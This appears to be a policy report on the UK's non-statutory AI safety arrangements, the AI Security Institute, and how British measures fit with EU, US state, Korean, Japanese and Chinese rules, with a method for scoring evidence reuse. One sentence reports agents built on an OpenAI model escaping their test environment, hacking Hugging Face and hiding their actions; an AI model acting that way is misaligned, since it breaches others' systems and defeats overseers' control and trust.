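# Making UK AI safety rules work with those of other countries

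## The UK's AI safety rules and the foreign rules they meet

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Existing regulators apply their own statutes to AI, and a government institute tests the most capable models with their developers' consent. Ministers have promised a dedicated bill since 2024 but have not introduced one. Most of the advanced models used in Britain come from the United States and China, while British AI companies sell into the European Union, the US and Asia. UK safety measures therefore tend to apply to companies already subject to foreign rules. How well these measures work depends largely on interoperability, the degree to which work done to satisfy one country's rules can be used under another's, even though the rules differ.

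The British government uses "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). This wide definition covers both a biased diagnostic tool in a hospital and loss of control over a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Different parts of the British state deal with these two problems, under very different powers.

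### Five principles and the regulators that apply them

The present arrangement dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a statement of policy without legal force. In it ministers gave regulators five principles to apply to AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
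- contestability and redress, meaning that people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it

Ministers chose not to put the principles into statute at first, though they expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have regard to them later. The then technology secretary defended the approach as pro-innovation and pro-safety, and said it had to remain agile, in the foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to the white paper consultation. The duty is still not in law, and in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 a speaker again asked the government to give the principles a statutory footing (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

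A principle therefore has legal effect only where a regulator can apply it through a power it already holds. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, so it can act against an AI system that handles personal data unfairly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against online platforms, and the Act covers some AI-generated content. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms whatever software they use, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including AI tools that diagnose disease.

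In *AI Security Institute*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Baroness Lloyd (2025) said the government believes existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at what ministers call "the point of use". She pointed to data protection, competition and equality law as rules that already apply. A hospital that deploys a triage system therefore answers to regulators, but the company that trained the underlying model mostly does not.

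Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised that division of responsibility in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent a risk. The government's best reply is that existing regulators have expertise a new AI regulator would lack. The MHRA, for example, knows more about diagnostic devices.

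This arrangement both helps and hinders interoperability. Sector regulators such as the MHRA already work with foreign counterparts and can use those channels for AI products in their sectors. The principles are also general enough that they are unlikely to conflict with other countries' laws. But a foreign authority cannot easily recognise compliance with a principle that nobody has the power to enforce, and for general-purpose models it has no British regulator to deal with.

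### The AI Security Institute

Britain has a testing body for frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Rough describes its main job as testing new models for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. Its research covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

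AISI is large for a body of its kind. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said it had over a hundred technical staff. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that AISI's US counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. That implies a budget of about $80 million for AISI. The government has since promised it a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

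AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot require a company to hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AISI worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested over 30 models since its founding. This is decent evidence that companies cooperate but weaker evidence about the terms, because a count of models leaves out how early AISI saw them, how deep its access went, and which models it never saw.

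The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Foreign governments also have some influence over AISI's access to models. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". They did not explain what the work was, but the wording suggests that the US had some part in it.

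The committee accepted the argument for keeping AISI out of enforcement, which is that a company may show more to researchers who cannot fine it. It proposed a separate statutory regulator, with AISI supplying technical evidence and ministers deciding how much risk the country should accept.

### The AI bill that has not appeared

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and ministers made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme. According to Emma Radmore's summary, *Government responds on governance of AI*, the government agreed in a reply to a Commons committee that AI needed specific legislation. It promised to consult shortly on a law for the few organisations developing frontier models, and said it would put AISI, which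 has since changed its name, on a statutory footing.

By the summer of 2025 ministers had stopped talking that way. When an MP asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, promised none and answered that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use. Narayan, who became a junior minister with the AI brief that September, later told the Commons that the government was relying on AISI, regulation at the point of use and a growing AI assurance sector (firms that check AI systems and vouch for them), according to Westminster Brief.

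Britain has no AI statute partly for commercial reasons. After Brexit, it presented itself to technology investors as more lightly regulated than the EU, as The Straits Times noted in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Ministers could also point to OpenAI, which pulled out of a planned British data centre project in 2026, citing regulation and energy costs. Narayan disputed that British rules and power prices were prohibitive. The withdrawal is also weak evidence against an AI bill, because Britain had no AI statute at the time.

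In the summer of 2026, agents built on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, verify a developer's safety claims, compel incident reports or stop a deployment. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and block releases.

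The government has moved some way towards legislating. Narayan said in his October speech that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used that power by mid-October, according to Rough. Otherwise, ministers have pointed to measures already under way, chiefly the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament on 30 November. That day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the AI plans of Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. He committed to passing the cyber bill and seeking an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, but announced no AI bill. Anyone designing a UK measure now should assume that no British authority will have statutory powers specifically over frontier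 developers in the near future, since even the committee's proposal is for the next session.

### Which department holds AI policy

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI policy until July 2026, when Burnham abolished it within days of taking office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where its work went. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Online safety went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

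The official list does not mention AI regulation. *The fall of DSIT*, in the trade publication Verdict, placed it with DBIST. That may well be right, since Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and DBIST, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Burnham has also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A foreign official who wants to discuss model testing should start with the Cabinet Office. One who wants to discuss the content of a future British AI law can call a minister, but the government has not publicly put any department in charge. The government may also lose expertise in the reorganisation. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise around them.

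### The foreign regimes

The European Union has the most complete system. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is directly binding in every member state and applies to any company that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, restricting or withdrawing models from the market, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk requirements were also due from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*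 (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay gives a British company that sells a recruitment tool in the EU more than a year of extra time to comply, but it gives providers of frontier models none.

Congress has passed no general AI statute, so binding US law on frontier safety comes from the states. The federal counterpart of AISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no general power to license or block models, and President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are mainly transparency laws that require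 developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They matter outside those states because the largest developers do business in both. It is uncertain how long they will last, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, administered by the Ministry of Science and ICT, came into force on 22 January 2026. It is a general statute like the EU's, but much lighter. Larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

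Japan also passed a general AI law in 2025, but without penalties. The AI Promotion Act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Under the act, the government expects companies to cooperate with its policy, and officials can investigate and advise. Of the foreign regimes, Japan's is the closest to Britain's in its general approach.

China regulates AI through a series of binding regulations on particular technologies rather than a single statute, and the Cyberspace Administration of China leads their enforcement. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Controlling content is a central purpose of these rules, so a Chinese approval is a poor guide for British safety testers.

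### Why the fit is pressing for Britain

Britain depends on AI models developed abroad. Firms with headquarters in the US and China develop most of the leading ones, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed, and those firms are outside British jurisdiction. The committee was especially worried about Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models are cheap and easy to adopt, and nobody can reliably recall them after release. The only safety work that protects a British user of such a model may be what its developer did for another government.

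Foreign governments can also cut off access. The Straits Times reported that Washington's willingness to block foreign access to the most advanced models was adding to calls in France and Germany to rely less on American technology. Narayan similarly said, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), that Britain could not risk relying entirely on technology built overseas. New investment in British chips and companies may reduce that dependence over time, but it will not soon produce a domestic substitute for every frontier model.

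AI companies based in Britain include Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, and start-ups such as the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the self-driving company Wayve. When they sell in Europe, they must follow the AI Act, even though Britain's own rules are light. If British tests and certificates aren't recognised there, they pay for the same checks twice. The same problem affects the government's hopes for AI assurance. The committee thinks Britain could become a global leader in exporting it, but foreign customers will usually want a safety assessment that satisfies their own regulator.

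The regimes compare as follows at the end of November 2026.

| Regime | Legal form | Main regulator or lead body | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Five non-statutory principles, plus existing sector laws | ICO, Ofcom, FCA, MHRA and others; AISI tests models but does not regulate | Sector laws bind; the principles and AISI's tests do not |
| European Union | One general regulation, the AI Act | European Commission (AI Office) for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for high-risk systems | Binding, with large fines; high-risk requirements start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
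| United States, federal | No general AI statute; policy and voluntary testing | No AI regulator; the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is AISI's counterpart | Mostly voluntary |
| United States, states | State statutes, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | State attorneys general | Binding; New York's law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | One general statute, the AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Binding, with small fines and a grace period |
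| Japan | One general statute, the AI Promotion Act | AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister | No penalties; relies on cooperation |
| China | Separate regulations for particular technologies | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding, with assessment and filing duties for many public services |

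## What interoperability means and how to test for it

Interoperability concerns whether one regulator will accept the evidence a company produced for another: test reports, risk assessments, certificates and incident records. For example, one government may require a developer to test a model's ability to assist cyber attacks. If a second government accepts the report, the developer need not repeat the test, however much the two countries' laws differ in other ways.

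Unlike interoperability, harmonisation makes countries' rules the same, as the AI Act does across the EU's member states. Regulatory alignment is a country's choice to keep its rules close to another's, which it can make alone. Britain could copy the AI Act's documentation duties without the EU's agreement, but the European Commission would not then have to accept documents filed in Britain. Two countries with identical laws have poor interoperability if each insists on a test by its own laboratory. Two countries that accept the same test report can be more interoperable, even if their laws are quite different.

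### How governments use the word

Officials rarely use the term this strictly. In its 2023 white paper, the UK government gave a central team the job of ensuring "interoperability with international regulatory frameworks". The team was to monitor how far UK principles aligned with foreign approaches and look for opportunities for interoperability. Elsewhere in the white paper, ministers used "coherence" and "compatibility" almost interchangeably, although the two are different. The difference matters in practice because the team could have reported close alignment without finding out whether a foreign regulator would accept any British document.

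The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has focused more on method. Its *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compares AI risk management frameworks and concludes that they all follow a similar process, which is "sometimes functionally equivalent". The OECD expects interoperability to cut compliance costs for companies and enforcement costs for governments. Karine Perset, who helps lead the OECD's AI policy work, has used the word more broadly. She said interoperability was critical from terms and definitions through to policy approaches, according to Biometric Update's *AI risk management evolves now it has to interoperate*.

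G7 governments have also applied the word to regulation itself. The UK government said in the white paper that it was working with Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, towards "consistent, proportionate and interoperable regulatory interventions". "Consistent" sounds like alignment, so the phrase covers two aims that a government could pursue separately. Academics writing about regulatory cooperation tend to prefer older terms from trade law, such as equivalence and mutual recognition. They usually place these on a scale from exchanging information to writing one common set of rules, which makes harmonisation the fullest form of cooperation rather than something separate from it.

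When "interoperability" is used loosely, governments can claim more than they have done. In October 2023 Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority called the two frameworks "aligned" (IMDA (2023)). The AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the Singaporean framework, called the crosswalk a step towards "harmonisation". Singapore's digital ministry said that interoperability "was achieved" through it (MDDI, *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*). The three claims differ, and the ministry's is the hardest to defend, because no regulator had agreed to accept anything.

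### A ladder with five rungs

It helps to ask how much of a company's work a second country actually accepts. The answers form a rough ladder.

1. **Shared vocabulary.** Countries agree on what their terms mean, or at least write down where the meanings differ. Japan's AI Safety Institute compared the terms in Japan's AI guidelines for business with American ones in April 2024, and compared the underlying concepts that September, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company still does all its work twice, but it is less likely to misread what either country wants.
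2. **Crosswalk.** Somebody matches the requirements of two frameworks item by item. A company can see which of its existing documents may be relevant abroad. The table that Singapore and the US produced belongs here.
3. **Shared evidence.** One document goes to several authorities, and each judges it under its own rules. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary framework in which companies report how they manage AI risks, as Inside Global Tech reported. Any government can read the same answers, though it remains free to ask for more.
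4. **Mutual recognition of assessments.** Each country accepts the other's test results or approvals under an agreement. Britain and the EU do this with inspections of medicine factories under their 2020 trade agreement, so a factory does not need a second routine inspection.
5. **Acceptance of a foreign regime as equivalent.** A country decides that another's whole system protects people well enough and stops checking case by case. The European Commission decided this about British data protection law in 2021, which lets companies send personal data from the EU to Britain without extra safeguards.

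The examples for the top two rungs come from outside AI. Both depend on an agreed idea of what a good result looks like, which AI safety mostly lacks. An inspector can fail a medicine factory for not meeting a detailed written standard, but there is no comparably settled standard for how much help with a cyber attack is too much.

Experts can set up the lower levels of interoperability without changing the law. They have already set up many such arrangements, so it is worth examining what these deliver.

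### What a crosswalk achieves

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Microsoft supplied a crosswalk, hosted by NIST, that lists the headings of the relevant ISO clauses beside each NIST outcome.

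Some of the matches are useful. NIST wants staff to be trained in AI risk, and the crosswalk links this to the ISO clause on competence. A company that already keeps training records for an ISO audit can probably show them to an American customer with little extra work. A list of such matches can save days for a compliance team working through two long documents.

Other matches are weak. NIST calls for a process for retiring AI systems safely, which the crosswalk matches only to a general ISO heading on operating and monitoring a system. The most important row for AI safety probably covers NIST's outcome that developers demonstrate a system to be safe before deployment, with any remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance. The crosswalk matches this to ISO headings on event logs, monitoring, verification and risk assessment. A company could do all of these things and find that its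 system was unsafe, so evidence that it had done them wouldn't demonstrate safety as NIST requires.

The crosswalk also contains plain mistakes. It labels ISO clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and it uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the published standard. Crosswalks also have to be updated as standards change. NIST marks an early one, for the risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894, as superseded, and a revised version followed in August 2025.

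The Singaporean crosswalk has a different problem, because the two frameworks do different jobs. AI Verify is a testing framework that companies use to assess their own AI systems through software tests and process checks. NIST (2023) mapped 19 broad categories from its framework to the process checks. The match is not one-to-one, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The crosswalk also leaves out AI Verify's software tests, since the NIST framework has no testing toolkit to match them to. FPF adds that a company can still use those tests towards NIST outcomes, for instance by running AI Verify's fairness metrics. But AI Verify sets no pass mark, so even with a complete set of results, an American reader must decide whether they are good enough.

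A second crosswalk, for generative AI, shows why counting matched rows is a poor way to measure fit. NIST (2025) matched actions in its generative AI profile to AI Verify checks, and one accountability check appears beside 19 actions. A company that completed this check could tick 19 rows, but its evidence is very unlikely to fully satisfy all 19 actions.

None of this makes the tables dishonest, since NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. That warning is hard to reconcile with the Singaporean ministry's claim that interoperability had been achieved.

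NIST has a better method, though its staff wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) defines a crosswalk as a table that records only that two items are related. A user still has to read both documents to find out how. The paper proposes that mappers also state the type of relationship. One requirement may equal another, contain it, form part of it, overlap with it or contradict it. The paper also proposes that mappers say whether they based this judgement on similar wording, similar meaning or similar results in practice. For safety evidence, similar results in practice matter most, because two laws can both demand "adequate testing" and still lead companies to run quite different tests.

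### The two-way reuse test

Anyone can go a step further than a crosswalk by counting how many of regime B's requirements a company can meet with the evidence it produced for regime A. The tester picks one company and product, lists every requirement of B that applies to that product, and asks whether B's regulator would accept the existing evidence for each one as it stands. Only a full yes counts, because a partial match often means running the whole test again. The tester then repeats the exercise with evidence produced for B and the requirements of A. Scarfone and colleagues similarly advise people who plan to map in only one direction to check the other, which sometimes reveals relationships they had missed.

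In an invented example, regime B has 20 requirements, and evidence prepared for regime A fully meets 12 of them, or 60%. Regime A has 10 requirements, and evidence prepared for B meets nine, or 90%. A company that complied with B first has one requirement left when it enters A's market, while a company that started with A has eight left when it enters B's. Adding the two counts together gives 21 out of 30, or 70%, which doesn't describe either company's position.

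Such a gap usually arises because B asks for more, or for more detail. B is not necessarily safer, since the extra requirements may only add paperwork. A's government can, on its own, immediately accept B's documents for the nine requirements they satisfy, which would save foreign companies time. It has much less control over the 60%. To raise that figure, it would have to persuade B's regulator to accept more, or change its own requirements so that companies produce the kind of evidence B wants. If A is Britain, accepting B's documents mainly helps foreign developers entering the British market, while raising the 60% helps British exporters.

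A raw count depends on how finely the drafters divided the text. If B's legislators split one of the unmet requirements into five, the score falls from 12 out of 20 (60%) to 12 out of 24 (50%), although the company's work and B's expectations have not changed.

The count also treats every requirement as equally important. Suppose two of the eight requirements that A's evidence fails to meet are an outside audit of tests for dangerous capabilities and a working procedure for withdrawing the model, and A's one unmet requirement is a test by A's own government institute. The other requirements on both sides concern documentation. If each of these three safety requirements counts for six and each of the others for one, the scores change a good deal.

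| Evidence produced for | Requirements of | Fully met | Raw score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 12 of 20 | 60% | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| B | A | 9 of 10 | 90% | 9 of 15, or 60% |

The weight of six is arbitrary, and any other weight would be a judgement too. A regulator might weight a requirement by the harm it prevents, while a company would weight it by the cost of meeting it, so they would reach different scores from the same facts. It is sensible to fix the weights before counting and publish them with the raw figures. Some mapping tables already record part of the information needed for weighting. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), which matches NIST's outcomes to a catalogue of security and privacy controls, has columns for the type of relationship and, optionally, its strength. But the strength of a match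 doesn't show how important the requirements are, because two trivial requirements can match perfectly.

Weighting does not work for conditions of entry. If B's law forbids release without an outside audit, a company that lacks the audit cannot sell there, even if the weighted score is 95%. These requirements belong in a separate list, before any percentage.

### Where a good score can mislead

Even a careful count can go wrong if the same word means different things in the two regimes. "Safety" is the most troublesome example. The British government uses the word to cover even bias in a medical tool, while AI Verify treats safety as only one of 11 principles and puts bias under fairness. A Singaporean company could submit a complete safety file that contained nothing about bias, and a British official might reasonably take it to be a full answer.

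The reverse problem, one idea under several names, is less dangerous, but it makes scores too low. The OECD (2026) tried to deal with it in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which includes tables of related provisions in other frameworks. The OECD notes that its guidance uses "identify" for an early step that another OECD framework calls "define" and NIST calls mapping, so someone who compared only the headings would count one step as three.

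A more serious error is to match a voluntary promise to a binding duty. The law firm White & Case expects the compliance obligations of international businesses to be "materially different" between jurisdictions, since some have legislated and others have not. A crosswalk easily conceals that difference, because a developer's promise to let a government institute test its next model may be worded almost identically to a legal duty to submit the model for evaluation. The developer can withdraw the promise, however, and the institute then has no remedy. A report on a completed test may be perfectly usable abroad, much more so than a promise of future tests. Anyone applying the two-way test should therefore record the legal force of each requirement and count only evidence that already exists.

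Some evidence exists but cannot be shared with another country's regulator. A report on whether a model can help to make a biological weapon may include the prompts that worked. The developer may have shared it under a confidentiality agreement, or the government may have classified it. If B's regulator needs the full report but can only have a two-page summary, the requirement is unmet, however good the test was. This is likely to happen most often with the most important evidence, so a count that assumes every document can be shared will overstate how many requirements are met, especially where the evidence matters most.

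### Does interoperability lower protection?

Critics can object that interoperability helps companies at the public's expense, because if B accepts A's evidence, companies will seek approval first wherever it is easiest. The way governments argue for interoperability gives this worry some support. In the white paper, the UK government justified having a central team work on interoperability mainly in terms of trade, investment and market access, although it also reported calls for protection from cross-border harms. The OECD hopes for lower enforcement costs, which a regulator could achieve by checking less.

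The objection is weak on the lower rungs, because a crosswalk or a shared report doesn't change B's requirements. In the invented example, the company that started with A doesn't have to repeat the 12 pieces of work that were already good enough for B, but it still has to meet eight more requirements before it can sell there. Protection falls only if B's regulator starts to accept evidence that doesn't meet the requirement, and a typed and weighted mapping makes that easier to spot.

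Higher up, the objection is serious, because a country that recognises foreign assessments gives up some of its own checks and adopts the other regulator's mistakes. Suppose a testing institute misses a given dangerous capability 20% of the time. If two institutes test independently and equally well, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second institute instead accepts the first one's report, the chance that both miss it goes back to 20%, and when they do, every other country that relies on the report misses it too.

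That calculation assumes that the two institutes make unrelated mistakes. In practice they may run the same public benchmarks and ask the developer for the same kind of access, in which case the second test will often repeat the first one's errors and add much less protection than it appears to. An institute that accepts the other's report on routine matters can spend the time on a different test, which is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

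The reply to the objection is only partly reassuring, because it depends on governments being selective about what they recognise and using the time they save for further testing. Britain could accept foreign documentation and routine test results fairly freely. For the few most important requirements, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, it should keep the ability to run its own tests, ask for the underlying data and stop relying on a foreign regulator whose work turns out to be poor. Companies would have to repeat some work, but only for those few requirements.

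## Comparing what each regime asks of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers now face five sets of binding rules outside Britain: the EU AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The newest is Illinois's SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits. Britain has only voluntary arrangements: promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and their cooperation with AISI.

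The binding rules overlap a great deal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting as common to the Californian, New York and EU rules. The differences mostly add to the time developers spend on compliance, and complying with one law rarely means breaking another.

### Which developers fall under the rules

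Legislators in all five places use the amount of computation in training, measured in arithmetic operations, as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties. *California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York and Illinois use the same threshold and counting method. South Korea's implementing decree also uses 10^26, but adds tests of how advanced the technology is and how widely it could harm people.

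The three states add a revenue test, under which a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

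A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained on 5 × 10^26 operations would have all the EU duties but, because of the revenue threshold, very few of the American ones. A British measure that relied on documents published under state law would have little to use for such a company.

California's threshold may change. From 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update its definitions, taking into account international standards and federal law. British law is not among the factors listed, so a British threshold could influence California's only indirectly, for instance through an international standard.

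### Safety frameworks and risk assessments

The most important shared document is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release and what it will do about the danger. California requires large developers to write one, publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year. It has to cover ten topics:

- use of national and international standards
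- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- mitigations
- the decision to deploy a model
- use of outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work
- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

New York's legislature first passed a rather different bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it wasn't specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The ten topics in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's almost word for word, though New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how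 they handle each one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same list, with a start date of 1 January 2028.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The texts support the first view on definitions and frameworks, since a company can write one framework for all three laws, but the requirements for filings and checks differ. New York and Illinois each require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and to pay a share of the regulator's costs, with renewal every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format. New York's financial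 regulator, which runs the state's scheme, can consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so the laws could diverge without a new statute.

The EU version of the framework comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that providers of these models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter, which CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described as the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Most of the large American developers signed the Code in 2025, but xAI signed only this chapter and Meta refused to sign any of it.

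Signing the Code does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, since the chapter states that even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that refuses to sign must still comply and show this by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Under the state laws, a large developer instead states its own method, follows it, and publishes a summary of the results when it releases the model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

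The assessments also cover different harms. In the three states, a catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of three ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyber attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. Signatories to the EU Code must assess similar risks as well as harmful manipulation, and must look for other systemic risks that the Code doesn't name. A developer could therefore spend weeks assessing a model's unusual skill at misleading voters for the EU without having to include it in an assessment for California.

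The regimes also differ in who reads the results. California requires public disclosure where the AI Act requires disclosure to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies must also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but the Code requires this only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

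The two-way reuse test roughly measures how well the EU and Californian requirements fit together. A framework containing only what the EU's Code requires would fully cover about six of California's ten topics: thresholds, mitigations, the deployment decision, outside assessors, security and governance. The company would have to add its use of standards, California's triggers for new disclosures, its response to incidents as California defines them, and a fuller account of internal use.

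In the other direction, the Code asks for seven specific items beyond a general description. A minimal Californian framework would fully answer about three of them: mitigations, allocation of responsibility and updates. It would lack:

- points during development that trigger quick tests
- a justified line between acceptable and unacceptable risk
- forecasts of when the company's models will reach the next tier of risk
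- an account of how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions

That gives 60% in one direction and 43% in the other. Another reader might classify an item or two differently, and most of the gaps on the Californian side can be filled by writing a few paragraphs rather than running a new experiment. Still, a company operating in both places probably saves work by starting with the EU text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies.

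South Korea requires much less paperwork. A developer whose model meets the Korean criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The developer does not have to publish a framework. The ministry would probably find much of an EU framework useful, but the developer would still have to file its results in Korea.

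### Who checks the developer's work

The regimes differ most on outside checks, because outsiders examine different things under the EU and Illinois rules. A signatory to the EU's Code must have independent experts evaluate the model, with two exceptions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises these as cases where the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or where the company cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must have adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Better access matters because companies have often restricted what outside testers can see. But the exceptions are quite wide, and the company is the first to judge whether one applies.

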